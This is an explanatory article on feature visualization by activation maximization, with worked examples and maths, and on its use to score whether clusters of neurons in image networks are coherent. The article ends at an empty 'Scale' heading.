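# Feature visualization by activation maximization as a measure of the coherence of a group of neurons

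## What does it mean for a group of neurons to be coherent, and why measure it?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks part of a trained network, often a single neuron, and a program adjusts an input image step by step until that part responds as strongly as possible. Researchers call the finished image a feature visualization and read it as a picture of what the part detects.

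In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) applied activation maximization to whole groups of neurons. They were less interested in the optimized image than in how strongly it activates the group. They took strong activation as a sign that the group is coherent, meaning that its neurons respond to the same or related features of the input.

### Neurons, weights and activations

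An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "sports car". It computes the label through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, a number set by training, and adds up the results. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Many image networks then apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

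For an example, take the car detector that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe in an image classifier named InceptionV1. This neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows at the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its weight for a wheel detector in an earlier layer is 2, its weight for a window detector is 1, and its weight for a fur detector is −1.5. A street photo that gives the wheel detector an activation of 3 and the window detector 2 produces 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. A photo of a dog that gives only the fur detector an activation, of 2, produces −3, which ReLU turns into 0. (Real neurons have far more inputs and usually add a constant as well.)

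The 8 and the −3 are pre-ReLU activations. Hod and colleagues use these because they expect the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is present. After ReLU, a neuron that the dog photo strongly inhibits has the same value, zero, as one that the photo inhibits only slightly.

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a car detector produces a grid of activations, one per position. This grid is called a channel, and Hod and colleagues count each channel as one neuron.

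A feature here is a property of the input that an activation tracks, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Many neurons track more than one feature, and these are usually called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues show an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. The model also has a dedicated car detector, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs.

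### Why look for groups at all?

One reason to measure coherence is that modern networks are too large for anyone to inspect neuron by neuron. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a Berkeley dissertation that reworks the 2021 study, Filan (2024) points out that they have as many as trillions of parameters and that a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others. Programmers cope with large programs by dividing them into parts that make sense in isolation, and if a network divided in the same way, a person could understand it part by part too. Without such a division, a person could understand each component only by understanding a large fraction of the others.

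Some networks do show structure at this larger scale. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compare studying single neurons to studying "tiny little veins" in anatomy, and ask whether networks also have something like organs. Some layers of InceptionV1 split into branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. In one of these layers, which has 480 neurons, all 30 that detect curves or related shapes such as circles and spirals are in a single branch of 96 neurons. If features were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be below 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Voss and colleagues note a possible confound, which is that the branch also uses a larger convolution than its neighbours. But convolution size can't fully explain the grouping, because the branch with the same convolution size in the previous layer specializes in colour and has no curve detectors.

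In that case the network's designers had already drawn the boundary. More often, every channel in one layer feeds every channel in the next, so anyone who wants groups has to find them. Filan separates the question of whether the network's structure divides into parts from the question of whether each part has its own function. A clustering algorithm can address the structural question by sorting neurons into groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. It can do this from the weights alone, without running the network on any images. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop version of the research by Casper, Hod and colleagues, names both properties in its title. Clusterability concerns the wiring, while local specialization is the degree to which particular groups of neurons carry out understandable sub-tasks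 of the network's overall task.

A network could easily have clusters in its wiring that do nothing in particular. Finding them would show how the network is wired but would do little to help anyone understand it.

### The idealized modular network

"Understandable" is the awkward word in that definition, since only a person can judge it. Hod and colleagues get around this by imagining a perfectly modular network and asking what traces its organization would leave for a program to measure. In this ideal network, groups of neurons perform sub-tasks, and the arrangement meets three conditions:

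1. The network needs every sub-task in order to perform well overall.
2. Only one group performs any given sub-task.
3. Each group performs only one sub-task.

If one group in such a network recognizes wheels, and the network needs wheel recognition that no other group can supply, then deleting the group must lower accuracy. Hod and colleagues call a group important if deleting it lowers accuracy, and they measure its importance by the size of the drop. If a second group also recognized wheels, deleting only one of them might not lower accuracy. If wheels had no bearing on the labels, even deleting both groups would not lower it.

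The wheel group is coherent because all its neurons contribute to a single sub-task, recognising wheels. Pictures containing wheels, or the parts and textures that go with wheels, should therefore tend to excite all of them. One neuron might respond to tyres and another to spokes, but the group would still be coherent because both features belong to the same sub-task.

This argument also relies on a premise that Hod and colleagues state openly, that neurons are "frequently understood as feature detectors". Filan regards this view with some suspicion. The dissertation quotes a deep learning textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, according to which some activations work like a counter or a pointer in a computer program. They help to organize the processing and have nothing to do with the content of the image specifically. A group of such neurons could have a single, vital job without responding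 to any family of visual features. So a lack of coherence is fairly weak evidence that a group has no specialized function.

A group can also be coherent because its neurons are near-duplicates. If a network contains several neurons with nearly the same weights and activations, clustering will probably put them together, and the resulting group will be as coherent as possible. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is less interesting than one whose neurons together perform a sub-task with several parts. They argue that duplicates aren't the only source of their results, but the definition of coherence doesn't exclude groups of duplicates.

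Even two neurons that always respond in opposite ways count as highly coherent, because the same feature governs both. The score for a group therefore sums the absolute values of its neurons' pre-ReLU activations, so that a strongly negative response raises the total as much as a strongly positive one.

Hod and colleagues built a toy case in which coherence is easy to recognise. They squeezed pairs of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset to half their width, set them side by side, and trained small networks to output the last digit of the sum, so that a 6 next to a 7 should give 3. The network has to extract information from two separate places, so different groups of neurons may specialise in different halves of the image. After clustering the neurons of the first layer, the team made a picture of each cluster from the correlations between its neurons and the input pixels,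 without activation maximization. Almost every cluster was selective for one half of the image, while random groups of the same size were much less selective.

This is about as easy a test as one could devise, and the team present it as an illustration, separate from their main experiments. It also shows how little "related features" may mean. The neurons in a cluster respond to the same side of the picture, but nothing in the result shows that the cluster recognizes a digit there.

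### Are whole neurons the right parts?

In the ideal network, each part is a set of whole neurons, and every neuron belongs to one set. But a polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, may well serve two sub-tasks. In that case, no division of the neurons gives each group a single sub-task.

Partly for this reason, much research on language models has moved from single neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, but some researchers still study groups. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) build features from small sets of neurons that are active together in models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. These groups overlap, unlike the clusters in the 2021 study, where the algorithm puts each neuron in exactly one cluster. For instance, the features for the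 weekdays share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use the term unit-level modularity for the arrangement in which distinct computations occupy separate sets of neurons, and treat it as the strictest of several kinds of modularity. They test for modularity using the double dissociation from neuroscience, in which removing one part must harm one function and spare another, and removing a second part must do the reverse. They applied this test to small networks trained on a set of cognitive tasks, looking at two that have nothing in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks whose neurons use tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, the best-known way of assigning neurons to tasks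 gave a dissociation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.47 when they allowed a linear transformation to mix the neurons before dividing them up. Networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, scored 0.59 without any mixing.

A network can be modular even if a search through groups of whole neurons finds no coherent ones. Failing to find coherent groups is therefore only limited evidence that a network isn't modular. This limitation doesn't count against a coherent group that the search does find.

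### A measure for screening

Researchers use proxies mostly because having a person look at each group and say what it does takes so much labour. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. They give seven separate arguments to show that one family of neurons detects curves. For example, they check which photographs excite the neurons, test them on synthetic curves, and rebuild the detector by setting its weights by hand.

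The 2021 study had many groups of neurons to evaluate. One of its mid-sized networks has 13 convolutional layers. The team divided this network's neurons into 16 clusters, then split each cluster by layer because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. That makes up to 208 groups in a single network, not counting the random groups used for comparison. The team also had several networks and four ways of clustering each one.

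Hod and colleagues took tools that people normally use to interpret single neurons, applied them to groups, and had a program compare the resulting numbers. Their aim, which they describe as "one step higher" than interpretation, is to test automatically whether a group is worth analysing. The method doesn't identify the sub-task that a group performs or show how groups relate to each other. They say they can't be sure that importance and coherence are reliably strong proxies for specialization that a human could understand.

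That is a reasonable standard for a screening tool, because a researcher loses only a few hours if the program passes a group that turns out to be uninteresting. Treating a pass as the finding itself is a problem, and Hod and colleagues come close to doing so when they read their scores as evidence that the clusters "tended to perform coherent sub-tasks".

Hod and colleagues say that when one image strongly excites a whole group of neurons, this suggests that the neurons detect related features. Concluding that the network has learned a concept is a further inference that needs its own evidence, even when a clear and recognizable image makes it very tempting.

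## How is an image computed that strongly excites a neuron or a group?

One way to find an image that strongly excites a neuron is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. But if a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it's often unclear whether it is responding to the bird or the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The collection may also lack the image that would excite the neuron most. Activation maximization instead builds an image from scratch, so it isn't limited to existing photographs.

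### Climbing uphill

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. It is much like training a network, except that training adjusts the weights, while activation maximization freezes the weights and adjusts the image. A program does the following:

1. It starts with an image of random noise.
2. It runs the network on the image and records the activation of the target neuron.
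3. It works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. It returns to step 2, and stops when the activation no longer rises much or after a fixed number of steps.

As a formula, each round computes

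x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + η · ∂a(x<sub>t</sub>)/∂x<sub>t</sub>

where x<sub>t</sub> is the image after t steps, a(x) is the activation that the image produces, the fraction is the gradient, and η is the step size.

A network with two input pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One hidden neuron computes h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(left − right), so it responds when the left pixel is brighter. Another computes h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(right − left) and responds when the right pixel is brighter. The target neuron computes a = 2h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>, so it responds to contrast in either direction, but twice as strongly when the left pixel is brighter.

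Suppose the random starting image has a left pixel of 0.5 and a right pixel of 0.4, and the step size is 0.1. Only h<sub>1</sub> is active, so the activation is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Brightening the left pixel raises the activation at a rate of 2, and brightening the right pixel lowers it at the same rate, so the gradient is (2, −2). Each step adds 0.2 to the left pixel and subtracts 0.2 from the right.

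| Step | Left pixel | Right pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

In the third step the formula gives 1.1 and −0.2, and the program clips these to the permitted range. Further steps don't change the image. The finished image, white on the left and black on the right, is the feature visualization, and 2.0 is the visualization score.

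Now swap the two starting values. With 0.4 on the left and 0.5 on the right, only h<sub>2</sub> is active and the gradient is (−1, 1). After five steps the image is black on the left and white on the right, and the activation is 1.0. Every small permitted change from there lowers the activation, so the program stays put, at half the score that it reached from the other start. Such a point is a local maximum, an image that beats all its neighbours without being the best overall. (From a uniform grey start the program wouldn't move at all, because both hidden neurons are at zero and the gradient vanishes.)

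Without a limit on the image, the program could keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, matched the average in the training data. For a neuron in the first layer, the best image with a given norm is exactly a scaled copy of the neuron's weights. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the image's norm must be 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), which produces an activation of 5. Deeper neurons generally have no such formula for the best image.

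In principle, a deep neuron's activation could have a huge number of local maxima. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per neuron, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. The neuron may still respond to other things, since random starts may all lead to the same local maximum even when there are several.

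The number of steps also matters. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set out what became the standard recipe, used 2,560 steps per image. It reported that plain gradient ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it converges very slowly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps. A visualization score is therefore only a lower bound on how strongly a neuron can respond, and two scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same settings.

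### What to maximize

The same procedure works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the pixels. In the table below, a[i, j, z] is the activation of neuron z at position (i, j) of its grid, and s<sub>k</sub> is the network's raw score for class k. Most of the table comes from *Feature Visualization*.

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| One position of a neuron | a[i, j, z] |
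| A whole neuron (channel) | Σ<sub>i,j</sub> a[i, j, z] |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ<sub>i,j,z</sub> a[i, j, z]² |
| A class, before softmax | s<sub>k</sub> |
| A class, after softmax | exp(s<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(s<sub>m</sub>) |
| A direction in activation space | Σ<sub>z</sub> v<sub>z</sub> · a[i, j, z] |

DeepDream's objective squares the activation a of each neuron in a layer. The gradient of a² is proportional to a, so a neuron with an activation of 3 gets three times the weight of a neuron with an activation of 1. The process therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in the image, which helps to explain the hallucinatory pictures that made DeepDream famous.

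The two class objectives differ because of softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Suppose a network has only two classes, bee and fly, and gives each a score of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. Raising the bee score to 5 increases the probability of a bee to 95%. Lowering the fly score to −1 has the same effect, but doesn't make the image any more like a bee. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by maximizing the raw scores. They say the standard explanation is that softmax lets the probability rise by making other classes less likely, but add that softmax might just be harder to optimize through.

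Raw scores also have a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing the score for the hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to raise the score for the similar-looking impala too, perhaps even further. The softmax version rewards features that distinguish one class from the others. The better objective depends on whether the researcher wants to know everything that excites a neuron or only what is distinctive about it.

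The last row of the table covers directions, where v<sub>z</sub> is the weight of neuron z. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and got an image of a black-and-white mosaic. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides the weighted sum of activations by the overall size of the layer's activations, so that an image can't score well just by exciting the whole layer. For groups, researchers can add up the neurons' activations, as *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) does, or their absolute values, as Hod and colleagues do.

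### Why plain optimization produces noise

On a real network, the procedure described so far usually produces an image that looks like static. Nguyen and colleagues show one that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that no person would recognize as anything. These images are full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next.

Part of the reason is that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If the program shifts each value slightly in whichever direction raises the activation, the small effects add up to a large change, and nothing requires neighbouring pixels to shift together. An attacker can use the same effect to make an adversarial example by starting from a photograph instead of noise. A few steps of gradient ascent towards the class "ostrich" can make a network label a picture of a school bus as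 an ostrich, although the picture has hardly changed.

The architecture also contributes. Many convolutional layers use a stride, which means that the filter moves across the image in jumps of two or more pixels. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. When the program works backwards to compute the gradient, pixels 3 and 5 therefore receive two contributions and tend to get larger updates. In two dimensions this unevenness forms a checkerboard. Pooling layers, which summarize small blocks of activations, also cause it. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each block and sends the whole gradient back to the position of that value.

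Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand why the patterns form, but think strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation. The noise may also reflect something real about the network. Zhu and Cangelosi cite evidence that networks can classify well using high-frequency features that people don't recognize. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist adversarial examples show these patterns less often.

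### Regularizers

Most progress between 2009 and 2017 came from suppressing this noise. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied Erhan's method to convolutional classifiers and penalized extreme pixel values. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, and Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka shifted the image at random between steps. Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several regularizers to get more recognizable pictures. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues added a second network that generates realistic images. The 2017 article compared these approaches and added a better way to represent the image.

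**Frequency penalties** change the objective from a(x) to a(x) − λR(x), where R measures how jagged the image is and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 it is 3, and for 0, 0, 1, 1 it is only 1, although both rows contain the same amount of white. Alternatively, the program can blur the image slightly at every step, which removes fine detail before it builds up. Both methods also weaken real edges, because edges are high-frequency like the noise. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by smoothing areas of similar colour while largely leaving edges alone.

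**Random transformations** reduce noise in the image. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so the image has to excite the neuron on average over many slightly different versions. Fine patterns do this poorly. For example, a filter at a fixed place in the image with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 gives the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 a response of 2. If the pattern moves by one pixel, it becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the response drops to −2, so the average is zero. A broad edge is less affected by small shifts. A filter with weights 1, 1, −1, −1 gives the edge 1, 1, 0, 0 a response of 2, and still gives 1 if the edge moves one pixel to the right. The standard recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

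**Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a generator network G can produce. The generator turns a short code h (4,096 numbers in the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe) into a realistic picture. The program searches for the code that maximizes a(G(h)) by computing the gradient backwards through the target network and then through the generator. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way, so static rarely appears. This method produces the most realistic images, but it's hard to tell which parts come from the generator.

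**The decorrelated Fourier basis** leaves the objective alone and changes the coordinates in which the program takes its steps. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so pixels are a poor choice of independent dials. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and in photographs the strengths of these waves are much less correlated. The program stores a number z for each wave, multiplies it by a fixed weight w that is large for broad waves and small for fine ones, and converts the result to pixels:

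x = F<sup>−1</sup>(w · z)

Here F<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse Fourier transform. In plain gradient ascent the weight is applied twice, once when the program computes the gradient for z and once when it converts z back to pixels. A wave with a weight of 0.1 therefore changes a hundred times more slowly than one with a weight of 1. The program also transforms the colour channels so that they are no longer correlated.

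Since there is no penalty, fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently points towards it. In theory, the best image is also the same as before. But gradient ascent in these coordinates takes a different path and may end at a different local maximum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images. They made most of the pictures in their article by combining it with random transformations.

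### Getting more than one picture

A single optimized image can mislead even when it's clear. For one neuron in *Feature Visualization*, the image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The paper also optimized several images at once, with a reward for differing from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur texture, and photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

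The reward is a diversity term. For each image the program first computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly every pair of neurons in a layer responds at the same places:

G<sub>p,q</sub> = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> a[i, j, p] · a[i, j, q]

Summing over positions discards where things are and keeps which features occur together, so the matrix works as a summary of texture and style. The program flattens each matrix into a list of numbers, vec(G), and compares every pair of images b and c:

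C = − Σ<sub>b</sub> Σ<sub>c≠b</sub> vec(G<sub>b</sub>) · vec(G<sub>c</sub>) / (‖vec(G<sub>b</sub>)‖ ‖vec(G<sub>c</sub>)‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Because of the minus sign, maximizing C together with the activations makes the images differ more from one another. Maximizing C can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

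Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, got varied images by changing the starting image instead. They grouped the training images of a class into ten clusters by the similarity of their activations in the network. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started one optimization from each average. For the "grocery store" neuron, the resulting images showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network scored some of the produce images higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store", even though they were optimized for "grocery store".

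### Newer methods for images

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks such as vision transformers. Fel and colleagues found that images optimized for a vision transformer, even in the Fourier basis, contained far more fine detail than photographs do. They saw no such excess with older networks such as VGG. Their solution, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) at its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only its phase (where its peaks fall). The image then has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail at every step, with no penalty to tune.

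*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the new image to reference photographs, such as those that most excite the neuron, instead of maximizing the activation. It adjusts the image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the photographs. A picture with twenty copies of a dog's nose would produce too many high values in some channels, so the method discourages such repetition. It also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the target neuron, which helps to keep out irrelevant features, such as grass when the neuron detects an animal's face. The images are easier to understand, but the target's activation on the finished image no longer comes from a search for a maximum, so the method is a poor fit for the 2021 study, which relied on that score.

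Several other researchers have applied activation maximization to the features of sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximized one such feature and obtained an image of golf balls. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) extended the method to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. They optimized the model's compressed image code because extending the optimization to pixels was about ten times slower and added more checkerboard patterns. Even with regularizers, the search produced noise unless it started from an image that already expressed the feature somewhat.

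Their comparison also shows that a high activation doesn't guarantee a readable image. A jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur drove one of the model's ordinary neurons to an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation. An image with clear diagonal strokes drove a sparse autoencoder feature to 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and the strokes matched the composition of the photographs that excite the feature. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports similarly extreme responses in a model that predicts human brain activity. The image optimized for a face-selective brain region produced about four times the predicted response to a photograph of a face.

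### Replacing the hand-made constraints

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that such extremes result from the method itself. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). On this reading, the regularizer is an implicit assumption about what images are like. Total variation is a crude assumption because it treats a uniformly colored image as the most natural one possible. The most probable image may also be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence contains about 60 heads.

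They propose drawing samples from a different distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under a diffusion model trained on natural images, s(x) is the activation of the target feature, and β sets the weight of the activation. With β = 1, an image whose activation is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable as an equally natural image. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to natural images.

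To draw a sample, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished picture will look like, and the program measures the target's activation on that estimate. It then removes a little noise and adjusts the image slightly to raise the activation. Some earlier diffusion-based methods, such as *DEXTER* (Carnemolla et al., 2025), instead search for a text prompt whose generated image excites the neuron. A prompt can only steer the image towards things that words can describe, and many features have no obvious name.

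Zhou and colleagues compared their method with MACO and a prompt-based method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four human raters, who didn't know which method had made which images, scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92, and the prompt-based method 1.95. The gap is large, but the study is a small pilot. The new method is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimization, and its samples may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

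### Text

Language models pose a different problem, because their input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program can't change a token gradually along the gradient as it can a pixel's brightness, because there's no token 1% of the way from "dog" to "cat". In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) adapted a technique that other researchers had developed to attack chatbots. The program uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would raise the activation. It draws candidates from the 512 most promising tokens at each position, tests them by running the model, and keeps the best. The objective is the activation minus a penalty for text to which the language model assigns a low probability. The program runs eight versions of the prompt in parallel, each with a different penalty, so the researcher can choose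 between more natural text and a stronger response.

One neuron in the model Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and "i.e.", and also to the misspelling "exmaple", which would be hard to find by searching a dataset. But 60 runs from different random starts reached maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. Unlike in the image networks that Erhan and colleagues studied, the search here can get stuck in many local maxima, so a low score may only mean that the search failed.

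Later methods mostly try to escape those traps. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) periodically has a language model rewrite the prompts, because reaching a better prompt may require changing several tokens at once. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) first grows several prompts token by token, keeping the ones that most excite the target, and then swaps tokens. It reached a higher activation than the original attack technique for 70% of 486 sparse-autoencoder features of the model Gemma 2 2B.

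Cardoso and colleagues also tried adding the penalty for unnatural text to the attack technique. This lowered the activations and did not significantly change how easily three raters could recognize the feature in the prompts. Prompts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret, even when they were gibberish. This suggests that a prompt that strongly excites a feature can be informative even if it looks unnatural, at least for features that a sparse autoencoder has already separated from one another.

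## Why would one image that excites a whole group show that its neurons belong together?

Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of their study, score a group of neurons c by searching for the image x that makes this sum as large as possible:

S(c) = max<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>i∈c</sub> |a<sub>i</sub>(x)|

Here a<sub>i</sub>(x) is the pre-ReLU activation of neuron i. Activations of 4, −2 and 1, for example, give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, a sum of absolute values called an L1 norm. In a convolutional network each neuron has a grid of activations, so the program adds the absolute values within each grid and then adds the totals (an L1 norm of L1 norms). The program runs for only 100 steps, with random shifts and rescaling but no penalty on the image.

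The score depends on how strongly a single image can activate every neuron in the group at once. It can't exceed the sum of the largest absolute activations that the neurons can each reach separately, and it equals that sum only if the same image is best for every neuron. If two neurons can each reach 5, but the best image for the pair gives them 3 each, the score is 6 out of a possible 10. Neurons that detect related features should come close to their maximum score.

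The relevant evidence for whether the neurons belong together is the share of the possible total, 60% in this example. But Hod and colleagues use the raw total, 6, which also depends on how strongly each neuron can respond by itself.

### A case with an exact answer

A hypothetical group of simple neurons shows how far the score tracks agreement. Suppose each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w<sub>i</sub> · x, and the image x has a norm of at most 1. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) uses a similar restriction to define the visualization of a neuron.

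An absolute value is either the number itself or its negative, whichever is larger. The sum of absolute values is therefore the same as (Σ s<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>) · x with the best choice of signs, where each s<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1. For any given signs, the best image points in the same direction as the vector in brackets, and the total response equals that vector's length. So the best possible score is

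S = max<sub>s</sub> ‖Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>‖

This is the length of the longest vector you can make by adding or subtracting each neuron's weight vector. Markopoulos, Karystinos and Pados (2014), in *Optimal Algorithms for L1-subspace Signal Processing*, proved the same identity to find the main direction in a dataset without giving outliers too much influence.

If n neurons have identical weight vectors of length 1, the vectors add up to a vector of length n, so the score is n. If the weight vectors are instead orthogonal (at right angles), one neuron's preferred pattern has no effect on the others, and Pythagoras' theorem gives a score of √n. For sixteen neurons, the scores are 16 and 4. The image for the orthogonal neurons has to contain all sixteen preferred patterns, and with a norm of 1 it can include each at only a quarter of its full strength, since 16 × (1/4)² =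 1.

| Sixteen neurons | Length of each weight vector | Score | Share of possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 16 | 100% |
| Two orthogonal patterns, eight copies of each | 1 | 11.3 | 71% |
| Cosine similarity of 0.25 between every pair | 1 | 8.7 | 54% |
| All orthogonal | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| All orthogonal | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Eight identical neurons and eight exact opposites | 1 | 16 | 100% |

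As long as the weight vectors have the same length, the score does roughly what Hod and colleagues want. No group of sixteen such neurons can score below 4, and the score rises as the neurons become more alike. But different kinds of groups can get the same score. A group with eight copies each of two unrelated detectors scores 11.3, and so does a group of sixteen neurons with a cosine similarity of about 0.47 between every pair. A researcher would probably describe the first group as two sub-tasks and the second as one.

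A program can also miss the best score, even in this simple setting. The number of sign patterns doubles with every added neuron. Markopoulos and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always solves it. They also warn that an earlier algorithm, which alternately updates the signs and the direction, may stop at one of many local maxima.

Gradient ascent has the same weakness. Suppose two fairly similar neurons have weight vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60°. Gradient ascent can end at a score of 1.73, the length of the vectors' sum, or at 1, the length of their difference. About a third of random starting images excite one neuron and inhibit the other, and these lead to the score of 1. Two orthogonal neurons score 1.41 from any start, so after one unlucky start the related pair scores lower than the unrelated pair. Several random starts would usually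 reveal the problem.

### Unrelated neurons don't always compete

The orthogonal neurons score badly because a limit on the image can prevent both from responding fully at once, and how much this lowers their score depends on the limit. Suppose one neuron reads only the left pixel of a two-pixel image and another reads only the right pixel, each with a weight of 1. If the whole image has a norm of at most 1, they score at most 1.41 together, while two copies of the same neuron can score 2. But if each pixel only has to lie between −1 and 1, both neurons can respond fully, and the unrelated pair can also score 2.

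This would matter if anyone used visualization scores on the toy network that adds two handwritten digits. A neuron that responds to the left digit and one that responds to the right digit use different pixels. If the only constraint on the image were a limit on each pixel's value, one image could fully excite both, so a group that mixed both kinds of neuron might score as well as a group that specialized in one digit.

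In deeper layers of a network, an image of a dog next to a car might excite both a dog detector and a car detector, but appearing in the same image doesn't make the two features related. This is probably the weakest point in the argument that features are related if one image excites them all.

Convolutional networks limit the problem by adding up activations over all positions. Suppose each channel reaches 100 when its preferred pattern fills the image. Two car channels can then reach 200 together. A car channel and a dog channel that each get half the image reach 50 each, or 100 together, unless the program finds a pattern that excites both in the same place. So the channels' features compete for space even if nothing limits the image as a whole.

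### Scale

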